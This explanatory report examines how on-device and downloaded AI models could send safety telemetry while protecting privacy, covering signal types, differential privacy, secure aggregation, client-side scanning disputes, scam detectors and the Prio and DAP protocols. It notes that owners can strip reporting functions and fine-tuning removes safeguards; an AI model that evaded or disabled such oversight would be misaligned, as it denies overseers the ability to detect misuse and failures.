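# Privacy-preserving safety telemetry for on-device AI systems

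## Local models, the harms at issue and the signals a device could send

On-device AI runs on the user's own phone or computer instead of a company's servers, so ordinarily only the user sees what goes into the model and what comes out. Safety telemetry is data that a device sends automatically so that others can learn when the model fails or when someone uses it to do harm. A report detailed enough to expose a fraudster could also expose the letters of innocent people, but removing enough detail to protect everyone may leave too little to act on. Whether telemetry can protect privacy and still be useful depends on the model, the harm and the signal.

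### What runs on phones and laptops

Apple and Google both build language models into their phones. According to Apple, its standard on-device model, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that training adjusts. The larger AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active for each request while the rest stay in flash storage. The larger model needs 12 GB of memory. According to MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026), this limited it to the iPhone 17 Pro models and the iPhone Air when iOS 27 came out in September 2026; the iPhone 16 line and the two iPhone 15 Pro models ran the standard features, and older phones ran none of them.

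Google's counterpart is Gemini Nano. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, reported that it had reached over 140 million devices and announced a successor, Gemini Nano 4. On Android, Gemini Nano summarises recordings, suggests replies, translates, proofreads and flags likely scam messages. Desktop Chrome has its own copy, with 2 or 4 billion parameters depending on the computer's graphics hardware.

Laptop and desktop owners can download and run more capable models. These are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to copy. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. One model that scored 46, Qwen3.6 27B, takes up only 15 GB. These scores are for the full-size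 models, and the compressed copies that people actually run typically score one to three points lower, sometimes more. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, according to *Open-weight models* by the research institute Epoch AI. Some of those open-weight models are too large for a home computer. For models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, Epoch AI estimated the lag in August 2025 at 6 to 12 months.

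These systems are private partly because of where they run and partly by design. On Android, a system service called AICore runs Gemini Nano. According to *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024), AICore cannot reach the internet directly and keeps no record of a request or its result after processing. A keyboard app can offer replies suggested by the model without itself reading the conversation. LM Studio (2026), which makes a desktop program for running downloaded models, promises in its privacy policy that local chats and documents never leave the machine.

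"Local" means only that the model runs on the device; the surrounding software may still send data elsewhere afterwards. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that Gemini Nano powers scam detection in Chrome without sending users' data to the cloud. But Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) had already explained in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that for users who opt in to Enhanced Protection, Chrome sends the model's summary of a suspicious page to Google's Safe Browsing service. The two accounts are consistent only if "data" excludes these summaries. In May 2026, heise online's *Chrome* reported that version 148 of the browser had dropped the words "without sending your data to Google servers" from its on-device AI setting, for unclear reasons.

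With a cloud service, by contrast, every request reaches the provider's machines, so the provider can log it, run a classifier over it, have staff read conversations that look dangerous and suspend the accounts behind them. Much work on AI oversight assumes this access. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use, and found that fifteen already have commercial technology in production. However, the evidence came from major commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage.

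Some servers are designed to hide the content of requests from the company that runs them, as processing on a phone does. Apple sends requests that are too demanding for the device to Private Cloud Compute, where Apple says it neither stores the content nor has access to it. Apple may collect the approximate size of the request and response, the feature involved and the time taken.

### Who controls the model

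A vendor-managed model is an on-device model that the maker of the operating system or app installs, updates and can switch off. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser does this. Chrome downloads the model when a website or extension first calls one of its AI functions. It checks for new versions each time it starts and switches to them while running. It deletes the model when disk space runs low or when an employer's policy disables the feature, even in the middle of a session. Users may not know the model is there. In *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome*, heise online investigated a blogger's complaint about an unrequested 4 GB file. It could not reproduce the download on its own machines, but found that Google's documentation allowed for something similar.

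An owner-controlled model is one whose weights the user has downloaded and runs in software of their choice, such as LM Studio or Ollama. The distinction depends on who controls the software, because the weights may be closely related to those of a model that a vendor controls. For example, Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, which Google also releases under an open licence, so versions of the same model can run with Google's filters on a phone and without any filters on a desktop.

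A vendor can add a telemetry reporting function in its next update, but the owner of a downloaded model can choose a program that has none or delete the function from one that does. Ansari adds that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) removes the safeguards inside a model, although controls outside it can survive.

Nobody knows how many owner-controlled models are running, but internet scans can find some of them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 hosts running Ollama in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly half could call tools, for instance to execute code. Some of these hosts may be rented servers, and this kind of scan misses every laptop whose model only its owner can reach.

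### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse occurs when a person uses a working model to do harm. A fraudster might paste a fake bank notice into a phone's built-in writing tool and ask for a more official tone. The tool would do the same for an honest bank clerk, so the text alone may not reveal the fraud. Downloaded models can enable more serious harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers did this as a test, so it is evidence of capability rather than of a crime. But anyone with the weights and enough hardware could try the same without a provider monitoring them.

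A model malfunctions when it fails or does harm without anyone intending it. MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts*, a review of Apple's 2025 software, reported that the models often refused to respond when a request contained the name of an Apple product. A worse, hypothetical case would be a heavily compressed model on a laptop that summarises a doctor's letter and omits the "not" from "do not take with alcohol".

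Vendors already catch the crudest failures without learning anything about the user. After an update, AICore keeps the old model beside the new one for up to three days and reverts if the new one produces an error, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. This kind of fallback would miss a fluent summary with the wrong meaning, because it produces no error.

The two harms also differ in what the user wants and in how common they may be. Someone whose model garbles a letter would usually be glad for the maker to know, and thousands of others may have had the same problem. A fraudster doesn't want the maker to know, and may be one user among millions.

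### What a device could send

Suppose a safety filter on the phone has caught the fake bank notice. Zhang and Couque describe such filters for Gemini Nano that check both the request and the result before the app receives anything. The device could then send nothing, or send one or more of five kinds of signal, which the table lists from least to most revealing.

| Signal | What the device might send | What the recipient learns |
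|---|---|---|
| Count | "The filter fired twice today" | Something set it off |
| Category | "Fraud, twice" | The type of content |
| Match to a known pattern | "Same as entry 4,117 on the list of scam texts" | The exact item, for anyone who holds the list |
| Excerpt | "Your account is locked. Confirm your PIN at..." | The user's own words |
| Identity | An account name, phone number or device number | Whom to warn, block or investigate |

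Most of these have counterparts in use. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the company to collect a count of requests but not their content. Chrome's scam detection sends something close to a category, the apparent intent of a web page, although there the local model does the detecting and examines the website, not the user. Apple's plan to scan iCloud photographs, announced in 2021 and later dropped, relied on matching against a list. Excerpts reach Ollama only when users paste them into a support request.

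Identity is harder to separate from the other information than the table suggests. Any message sent over the internet carries a network address, and LM Studio acknowledges that it receives one whenever the program checks for updates. Even a message containing only a count can therefore help identify its sender, unless an intermediary removes the address. A rare category can also nearly identify someone if only one person in a small group could plausibly fit it.

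### The techniques and what each one protects

Federated analytics means computing statistics over many devices without collecting each device's raw data for people to read. A phone maker could use it to count the phones on which the built-in summariser refused a request today. Each phone would check its own history and send a one or a zero for the maker to add up, while the letters that people wanted summarised would stay on their phones. Apple already gathers aggregated trends, including trends about the content that its AI features process, from users who agree to share analytics. Apple says it does this to improve the product. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes a related arrangement on Android, in which features help train a shared model through a gateway whose core code is public.

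The maker could still look at each phone's answer as it arrives. Secure aggregation prevents this with cryptography that lets servers learn the sum of many reports but no single report. For example, two phones that have counted 3 and 5 refusals might share a secret random number, 40. The first phone adds it to its count and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends −35. These add up to the correct total, 8, but someone who doesn't know the secret can't recover either count. Real protocols do this with many phones and draw the secrets from a very large range.

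An enclave, or trusted execution environment, can serve the same purpose. It is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Phones could send encrypted reports that only the program inside the enclave can decrypt and add up. WhatsApp uses enclaves to compute totals from its Scam Alert feature. Enclaves can also run whole models. DuckDuckGo offers chats with two open-weight models that a company called Tinfoil hosts in enclaves, so that Tinfoil cannot see the prompts or replies.

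Before sending its report, the phone uses remote attestation to check that the enclave is running the right program. It receives a hardware-signed statement containing a fingerprint of the enclave's software and compares that fingerprint with the one for the program that only adds. If the operator has substituted a version that saves every report, the fingerprints differ and the phone sends nothing.

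All of this protects the reports on their way to the total, and the total itself can still give a person away. If 412 phones in a trial saw a refusal on Monday, and the figure becomes 413 when one volunteer joins and nothing else changes, everyone knows what happened on that volunteer's phone. Differential privacy deals with this leak. It is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one person's data, and designers usually meet it by adding random noise. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces the result, and let D and D′ be any two collections of data that differ only in what one person contributed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

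Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality means that no result may be much more likely with one version of a person's data than with another. The number ε limits how far the probabilities may differ, by a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 148 at ε = 5, which is a very weak limit. The number δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed this ratio. Designers keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen person's full record would satisfy the inequality with δ = 1/n.

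With δ = 0 and ε = 1, an observer who thinks it 1% likely that a certain phone saw a refusal can be at most about 2.7% sure after seeing the published total, even if the observer knows every other phone's answer. For a plain count of phones, this takes noise that typically shifts the total by one or two, which is negligible in a total of 10,000 but makes a total of one useless. Each phone can add noise before sending, which is local differential privacy, or somebody can add it once to the total, which is central differential privacy and needs less noise for the same ε. In both forms, repeated publications weaken the protection because their ε values add up, and the guarantee does not prevent anyone from drawing conclusions about a whole group and applying them to its members.

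Two more terms come from disputes over private messaging. End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and the recipient hold the keys to a message, so when Ann writes to Ben, the company that carries the text handles only scrambled characters. Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's device for prohibited material, then blocking, flagging or reporting any that is found. A messaging app might compare Ann's photograph with a list of known abuse images before encrypting it, which examines what she sends without breaking the encryption. By this definition, the filters on Gemini Nano already do client-side scanning, and the dispute is mostly about reporting the results.

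### Four views

Some people hold that detection should stay on the device, which would warn the user and leave any further step to them. Others would let the device send aggregate totals, provided that no one can trace any part of them to a person. A third group disagrees with both and holds that certain harms are grave enough to justify reporting individual cases, including the content and the user's identity, once the evidence passes a set threshold. A fourth group argues that monitoring has to happen outside the device, where models are distributed or where the harm occurs, because users who control their own models can remove any monitor.

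## The view that detection should stay on the device and the user should decide

On this view, software on a phone may warn its user or refuse a request, but it must not report anyone by itself. Fourteen security researchers and cryptographers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, wrote the best-known defence of this position, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), after Apple announced its plan to scan iCloud photographs. *Bugs in our Pockets* compares client-side scanning with antivirus programs and ad blockers, which also search a device but do so to protect the user, whereas client-side scanning "acts against the user".

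The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, makes the same distinction in its definition of client-side scanning. Its *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) describes the practice as monitoring "by someone or something other than the user". The Society advised Ofcom, the British communications regulator, not to accredit any such technology under the Online Safety Act.

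Both documents concern photographs and messages, not requests to a language model. But Abelson and colleagues extend their objection to any space that people intend to be private, whatever the technology, and warn that a scanner could read notes people wrote only for themselves. A draft in a phone's writing tool is such a note until its author sends it.

### The case against a device that reports

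If Ann's phone scans a photograph she is sending to Ben and reports a match to a third party, that party learns something about the message even though the encryption is intact. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, made this point about a European Union proposal in *New Branding, Same Scanning* (2024). She argued that forcing messages through a scanner before they are encrypted undermines encryption as surely as tampering with it directly. In October 2025 she said that Signal would leave the European market rather than weaken its protections in this way. A request to a local model is even more private than an encrypted message, because it was never going to leave the device.

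Abelson and colleagues argue that a scanner installed for one purpose can serve another. "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them," they write. In their account, only policy limits a scanner to images of child abuse, and a software update could extend it beyond images. Outsiders would struggle to notice a change to the list of image fingerprints it searches for, because the law forbids most people to possess the original images. An attacker might also alter a real abuse image so that its fingerprint matched that of a political photograph, and the list's curators would then add the fingerprint in good faith. A detector built on a language model might be easier to redirect, since a new sentence of instructions could change what it looks for.

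This part of the case depends on a prediction about what governments and companies will do, so it is less certain than the point about encryption. The vendor that manages a phone's model can already install new software on the phone, whether or not it already has a scanner. But a working reporting channel would make that power easier to use and give a court or a ministry something specific to demand.

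Another objection is that scanning searches everyone without suspicion. Police ordinarily need a suspect and a judge's approval for a wiretap, while a scanner on every phone searches the whole population to find suspects. Abelson and colleagues call this "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". They accept some searches of devices, under principles from a 2019 Carnegie Endowment study of police access to phones. Those principles require legal authorisation and a tool that works only on the phone in question. A scanner that came with every phone but stayed inactive until a judge approved its use would still not meet them, because criminals or foreign states could exploit it in the meantime.

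Supporters of scanning answer that little or nothing leaves an innocent person's phone, but that depends on how often the scanner flags innocent people. Abelson and colleagues cite Europol, the European police agency, which searches text for some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. They argue that the same method, used on everyone's phone, would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers.

The scanner could also endanger the people whose devices it searches. It needs privileged access to the device so that users cannot interfere with it, and somebody must be able to update it remotely. The Internet Society warns that criminals and hostile states could attack the same weakness on millions of devices. They could also study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it, or send a victim a harmless-looking picture that triggers a report.

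Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds regardless of whom the system notifies, even if it only shows the user a message. This position is stricter than their comparison with antivirus software suggests, because if the presence of a scanner is the danger, a scam warning that the user asked for is dangerous too. The position and the comparison are compatible if the user can refuse the detector and remove it, as with an antivirus program. The Internet Society lists informed consent as one of the ways scanning systems differ, and directs most of its criticism at scanning that the user cannot turn off.

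### How a local detector gets from a message to a warning

In October 2026 Google DeepMind and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, announced a detector for scams that unfold over a conversation. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes small Gemma models that run on the phone with "zero cloud data egress", meaning that no data is sent to the cloud. The Thai news site Posttoday (2026) reports that scams account for more than half of the criminal cases in Singapore and have cost over 4 billion Singapore dollars since 2019.

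Siew (2026), in *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams*, explained that existing cloud systems that look for malware in messages cannot read encrypted ones. A detector on the recipient's phone can, because the phone has already decrypted them. Siew quotes Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, as promising to protect potential victims "while keeping their personal messages on their devices".

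Punto Informatico's *Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone* describes the detector's two stages. To save power, a light program first checks each incoming message. If it finds signs of risk, a specialised Gemma model reads a larger set of messages and looks for manipulation, such as impersonation or an unusual request. The article's example is a false recruiter who chats pleasantly for several days and then asks for a processing fee. No single early message would look wrong, so the model has to follow the conversation. Google has not said how early in such an exchange the warning would appear.

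On 4 November GovTech released a trial version of AntiScam Pango, an Android app it developed with DeepMind. *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* (Wong, 2026) reports that the app reads message notifications. It therefore needs no cooperation from WhatsApp or Telegram. Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026) adds that the user must first grant access to the notifications. When the app suspects fraud, it shows an alert and explains why, but it does not block or delete anything. The user can check who the sender is, end the conversation, report it or carry on.

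The app may miss messages that produce no notification, presumably including those in muted chats. It mainly recognises scams in English, and it requires Android 12 and 6 GB of memory.

Google and GovTech trained the model on anonymised fraud reports and information about local fraud methods, without using citizens' private conversations, according to Punto Informatico. Siew reports that the local data should help the model recognise people posing as Singapore's banks, public institutions and well-known figures, and that training will continue as scams change.

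Posttoday puts the detector's accuracy at 89%, but gives neither the test set nor the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. The figure means little without them, since if 10 messages in 1,000 are scams, a program that never warned anybody would be 99% accurate. At the announcement in October, Punto Informatico noted that Google had published no detailed figures on effectiveness or false alarms, and in November Radar Digital found no independent verification of how well the app works in wide use. False alarms matter even when only the user sees them. In *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots*, a profile of one of its anti-scam staff, GovTech acknowledges that false alarms erode trust, while too much caution lets real scams through.

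Radar Digital says the text of a message leaves the phone only if the user submits a report, although the app may also send technical data and any usage information the user has separately agreed to share. The promise of "zero cloud data egress" therefore applies to the conversations but not to everything the app sends.

WhatsApp's Scam Alert and Google's messaging app follow the same pattern. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes how the messaging app warns users of a likely scam and lets them dismiss the warning.

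Apple's Communication Safety similarly checks photographs that children receive in Messages. A model on the device estimates whether a photograph shows nudity. If the model finds nudity, the phone blurs the picture, warns the child and offers ways to get help, including messaging a trusted adult. The phone also warns a child who is about to send such a picture. Apple receives neither the picture nor a notice that the model found anything. Apple later extended the feature to other ways of sharing pictures, and in 2023 turned it on by default for children under 13.

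Apple's original plan of August 2021 would also have notified the parents of younger children. Abelson and colleagues objected that such alerts could out LGBTQ+ children to their parents, and that most threats to children come from people they know, including family members. Apple dropped the parental alerts before it released the feature that December. Parents usually own a young child's phone, so the principle that a device should serve its owner would have supported the alerts, but the critics were defending the child who uses the phone.

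The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, distrusted even the local classifier. In *Apple's Plan to "Think Different" About Encryption Opens a Backdoor to Your Private Life*, India McKinney and Erica Portnoy (2021) warned that Apple could easily extend it to other kinds of content or to adults' accounts. Apple did bring nudity detection to adults in 2023, but as an optional warning that reports to nobody, so the extension did not bring the surveillance they feared.

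### Reports that the recipient starts

A warning protects only the person who receives it, but that person can try to get the sender's account suspended by reporting the message to the messaging company. End-to-end encryption does not prevent this, because the recipient can read the message and forward it. However, the company never saw the original, so it cannot tell whether the recipient invented the text to get an enemy banned.

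Message franking solves this problem. It lets a recipient prove to the provider what a sender wrote, without giving the provider a way to read any other message. Facebook introduced it in 2016 for encrypted conversations in Messenger. It uses HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a piece of data into a short tag, which nobody can forge without the key. In outline:

1. The sender's app picks a fresh random key k and computes the tag C = HMAC(k, m) for the message m. It encrypts m and k together for Ben and sends C alongside, unencrypted.
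2. The provider cannot read m, but it knows which account is sending. It computes a second tag, T = HMAC(s, C ‖ sender ‖ recipient ‖ time), using a key s that it never shares. The sign ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. It then delivers everything to Ben.
3. Ben's app decrypts m and k and recomputes C. If the result does not match the tag that arrived, the app rejects the message, so a sender cannot avoid accountability by attaching a false tag.
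4. If Ben reports the message, his app sends m, k, C, T and the delivery details to the provider, which recomputes both tags. A match on C ties the text to the tag, and a match on T ties the tag to the sender's account.

Ben cannot report worse words than he received, because finding a different message and key that give the same C is computationally infeasible. Until he reports, the provider can learn nothing useful about the text from C, because it lacks k. The provider can discard C and T after delivery, because Ben's app keeps them. In this version only the provider can check the proof, because only it holds s, so the police or a newspaper would have to trust the provider.

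The details are easy to get wrong. In *Fast Message Franking* (2018), Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues found a flaw in how Messenger handled attachments. They built an encrypted file that opened as one picture under one key and a different picture under another. A sender could use such a file to show the recipient an abusive image that would be missing from any later report. Facebook fixed the flaw.

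Franking can prove that a fraudster sent Ben the fake bank notice, but not that a local model improved the wording. It also can't be applied directly to a report about the model itself, because there is no provider between a local model and its user to add the second tag. This may not matter much for malfunctions. A user who submits a letter and its faulty summary has little reason to forge them, and the maker of a vendor-managed model can run the same letter through the same version to see whether the fault recurs.

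### What users will not or cannot report

Local detection and user reporting work best when the victim receives something harmful. The fraudster's phone sends no report about the fake notice, but Ben's phone may recognise it on arrival, and Ben has good reason to report it. Neither method helps when someone asks a downloaded model to turn a security fix into a working attack, because the victims see none of the exchange and only the attacker could report it. A warning on the screen might make a hesitant person reconsider, but a determined one will ignore it. Similarly, Paul Rosenzweig argued in Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning* that if users could switch a scanner off, most malicious users would do so or avoid the app.

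Opponents of scanning reply that compulsory reporting would not catch determined people either. Abelson and colleagues expect motivated groups to move to another app if the scanner sits inside one, which leaves everybody else under surveillance. This argument is strong for models the owner controls, since the owner can choose software without a reporting function. It is weaker for the writing tool built into a phone. Many fraudsters may use that tool because it is convenient, and some would not bother to replace it, so reporting would probably catch some careless offenders. The disagreement is about whether catching them justifies searching everyone else. Abelson and colleagues say it does not, because they found no design that gave the police substantial benefits without undue risk to law-abiding people. Under their position, investigators could still use victims' reports and, where there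 are grounds for suspicion, get a court order for a particular device.

Malfunctions are a different problem, because users who would gladly report one may not know it happened. Someone who reads only the summary of a doctor's letter cannot tell that it left out a "not". Suppose a model makes this mistake in one summary out of 1,000, one affected user in 100 notices, and one in ten of those reports it. A million summaries would then contain 1,000 errors and produce one report, which the maker could easily dismiss as a one-off.

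Scam detectors have the same blind spot, because fraud reports cover only the scams that somebody eventually recognised, and a model trained on them learns little about the rest. Email providers improve their spam filters using reports from millions of people who press "report spam". Abelson and colleagues point out that the providers can also compare messages across many accounts on their own servers. A detector confined to one phone cannot make that comparison.

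Google has not relied only on local processing for its messaging app. The Stack's *Google's anti scam AI will analyse your texts and calls* quotes the company saying it may briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages to detect spam, and use the resulting signals to train its models.

Supporters of local detection can answer that developers should test their models more thoroughly before release and ask volunteers to share examples afterwards. Both would help with common faults, but volunteers may not resemble other users, and they too will miss errors that aren't visible to users. The case against scanning is also weaker here, because it concerns searching people's devices for wrongdoing, and counting failed summaries doesn't involve accusing anyone. The worry about repurposing remains, because a channel that carries failure counts today could carry something else after an update.

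## The view that only totals should leave the device: noise and split trust

People who would let only totals leave the device think that most safety questions can be answered with counts that don't identify anyone. For example, to find out whether a summariser has started dropping the word "not", its maker needs to know how many summaries go wrong and whether that number rose after the last update, but not whose letters were summarised. Counts can also show how often the model refuses harmless requests, whether the fraud filter fires more in one language than another, and whether last week's fix worked.

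The engineers who build such systems make this argument about data collection in general, and applying it to AI safety is an inference. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, give the example of a health app whose operator wants to know which features people use most. One person's usage could reveal an illness, but the operator often has no interest in individual usage.

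Totals could also make up for users' failure to report errors. In the earlier example, a million summaries contained 1,000 errors and produced one complaint. If the phones counted errors themselves, the maker could see close to all 1,000. But a phone may not notice a missing "not" either, so it might have to count indirect signs, such as how often users discard a summary and ask for another.

A vendor that sees the count of fraudulent drafts rise could tighten its filter for everyone, but it could not identify the fraudster from the total, and very rare misuse may not show up in it. Supporters accept these limits to protect everyone else's privacy.

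### Noise added on each phone

Randomised response, a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, requires no trust in the server because each phone falsifies some of its own answers. Suppose the question is whether the summariser refused a request today. The phone tells the truth with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = 1, it tells the truth about 73% of the time. A "yes" is p/(1 − p) = e^ε times as likely from a phone that saw a refusal as from one that did not, which is exactly the limit that differential privacy sets when δ = 0.

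The false answers bias the total, but the server knows p and can correct for it. If T of n phones really saw a refusal, the number R of "yes" answers will on average be

pT + (1 − p)(n − T).

Solving for T gives the server's estimate, (R − (1 − p)n) / (2p − 1). For example, if 10,000 of a million phones saw a refusal and ε = 1, the server receives about 273,600 "yes" answers, nearly all of them false. It subtracts the roughly 268,900 it would expect if no phone had seen a refusal, divides the remainder by 0.46 and gets roughly 10,000.

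The estimate is not exact, because the number of false answers varies by chance. Each answer has variance p(1 − p), so R has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing by 2p − 1, as the server does, gives the typical error of the estimate:

√n · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1).

With a million phones and ε = 1, noise added on each phone typically throws the total off by about 960, compared with one or two when noise is added once to the finished total. Barnes and colleagues explain that a phone adding its own noise must add enough to hide its answer from the collector, which takes far more noise than hiding one person in a total.

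The error grows more slowly than the number of phones. With 100 million phones it is about 9,600, which is ten times larger but falls from 0.1% of the phones to 0.01%. Local noise therefore suits companies with very large numbers of users.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, give an example of how inaccurate an estimate can be when privacy is strong. A million phones report whether they have a sensitive app, which 1% of them do, and each phone flips its answer 49% of the time. The vendor would wrongly conclude about one time in three that nobody had the app. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a typical error of about 25,000 phones when the true count is 10,000. If phones flipped only 10% of their answers, the estimate would be much better, but nine in ten of the answers the vendor saw would be true.

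Colluding servers could not undo this protection, because even all of them together would hold only the noisy answers. The user must still trust the program on the phone to add the noise, and in a vendor-managed model the vendor wrote that program. The vendor must also limit how often it asks, because it could average out the noise in daily answers to the same question.

### Apple's polls and synthetic emails

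Apple uses noisy answers to study Genmoji, emoji that a model draws from a typed description. It wants to know what people commonly ask for so that it can test its models on realistic requests such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat".

Apple polls randomly chosen phones on whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. A phone may answer truthfully, name a different fragment at random or report no match. Apple says it sets the rate of random answers so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. That threshold is consistent with the error formula. In a yes-or-no poll of 100,000 phones at ε = 1, the typical error would be about 300, so a fragment that 20 people had typed could not be distinguished from the noise. Apple gives no ε in this account, so outsiders cannot calculate the protection. Apple also says the answers arrive without an IP address or an ID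 that could link them to an Apple account.

This method does not work for whole emails, because people rarely write the same one twice. For summaries and writing tools, Apple uses a language model to generate a large set of synthetic messages, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of phones. Each phone computes embeddings for a few of its user's recent emails, picks the synthetic message whose embedding is closest, and sends back a noisy signal of its choice. Apple then learns which messages phones chose most often. If the tennis message is among them, Apple can write variations about football for another round, then use the results to train or test its models.

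Synthetic data does not protect privacy by itself. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the belief that it does a dangerous misconception, because a generator trained on real records can reproduce them. Apple writes its first synthetic messages without looking at any user's email, so the main risk is that the phones' choices reveal something about users' email, and the noise protects those choices.

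A safety team could adapt Apple's method by sending out embeddings of typical scams or harmful requests and learning which ones resembled texts on many phones. But the team would have to think of the right examples first. If phones had to pick the nearest example, a new kind of fraud would add to the count for an old one.

Apple's system is opt-in, and users can stop at any time in the phone's settings. Requiring consent makes the system easier to defend, but it makes the sample less useful for studying misuse because a fraudster can decline. Apple also designed the system never to recover rare prompts, which protects someone who asks about an unusual illness but also hides a dangerous request that only three people have typed.

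### Splitting each answer between two servers

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh designed Prio to produce exact totals without showing any server an individual answer. Each phone splits its answer into random numbers, called shares, and sends one to each server. Suppose Ann's and Cem's phones recorded a refusal today and Ben's did not. This example uses arithmetic modulo 101, so numbers start again from 0 after 100. Real systems use much larger primes.

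| Phone | Answer | Share sent to server 1 | Share sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Ben | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| Cem | 1 | 14 | 88 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 2 | 30 | 73 |

Ann's answer is 1. Her phone picks 37 at random, then chooses 65 so that the two shares add up to 102, which is 1 modulo 101. Server 1 receives only the 37, which reveals nothing about her answer because the other share could make the total either 0 or 1. Once all the phones have reported, the servers publish their sums, 30 and 73. These add up to 103, which is 2 modulo 101, the correct total.

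A faulty or malicious phone could distort the total by sending shares of 50 instead of 0 or 1. Each server would receive only a random-looking number and add it to its sum. Prio therefore requires each phone to prove that its answer obeys a rule. For a yes-or-no question with answer x, the rule can be x(x − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy.

Neither server can check the multiplication alone, because it holds only one share of x. So the phone does the multiplication itself and encodes the inputs and the result as polynomials f, g and h, where h should equal f · g. It sends the servers shares of what they need to test this. They check whether f(r) · g(r) = h(r) at a random point r that the phone could not predict, and whether the final result is zero. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false proof almost always fails and the servers discard the report. If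 the proof passes, they learn only that the answer was valid.

In a test with five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy protection. A comparable system with an earlier type of proof was 267 times slower.

Prio keeps answers private as long as at least one server is honest. If both servers in the example collude, they can add 37 to 65 and read Ann's answer, and do the same for everybody else. The total, however, is correct only if every server is honest. A vendor that ran one of the two servers could subtract a few thousand from its sum and understate its model's failures.

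Prio also adds no noise, so an exact total can still expose someone, as in the earlier example of the volunteer who joined a trial. For this reason, Barnes and colleagues recommend combining split trust with differential privacy. Each server can add noise to its own sum, so the privacy guarantee holds even if the other server adds none. At ε = 1, the combined noise from both servers would typically shift the total by about two, compared with 960 if a million phones each added their own.

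### A standard that is still a draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing a common way to run systems like Prio. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues set out draft 20 of the protocol (DAP) in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* on 21 October 2026. DAP uses exactly two servers, a leader and a helper. Each phone encrypts one share for each server and sends both to the leader, which forwards the helper's share but cannot read it. After checking the reports, the servers give their sums to the collector, the organisation that wanted the total.

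The two servers may count each report only once, and they release nothing until a batch reaches an agreed minimum size. The draft leaves that size to the people running the system. It also warns that sending a report can itself reveal information. If a phone makes contact only when its fraud filter fires, the leader can tell that it fired without decrypting anything. Phones can avoid this by reporting at regular intervals, even when the answer is zero.

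The proofs establish that an answer is valid, but not that it is true. A phone can report no refusals when there was one, and someone who fakes thousands of phones can push a total up or down. Fake phones also threaten privacy, because a collector could put 999 reports of its own in a batch of 1,000 and subtract them from the total to learn the one real answer. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest requiring phones to authenticate, which is difficult for an app without accounts, and adding noise, which helps somewhat.

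Splitting trust also requires an independent partner. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, explained in *Built for Privacy* (2023) that it had chosen Divvi Up, a service of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). Mozilla argued that ISRG had staked its reputation on running the service faithfully and would resist even if Mozilla asked it to cheat. That argument about incentives is reasonable, but reputation offers less protection against a court order served on both organisations. The partners can also undermine the split by accident if both keep their unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, which could then put the answers back together.

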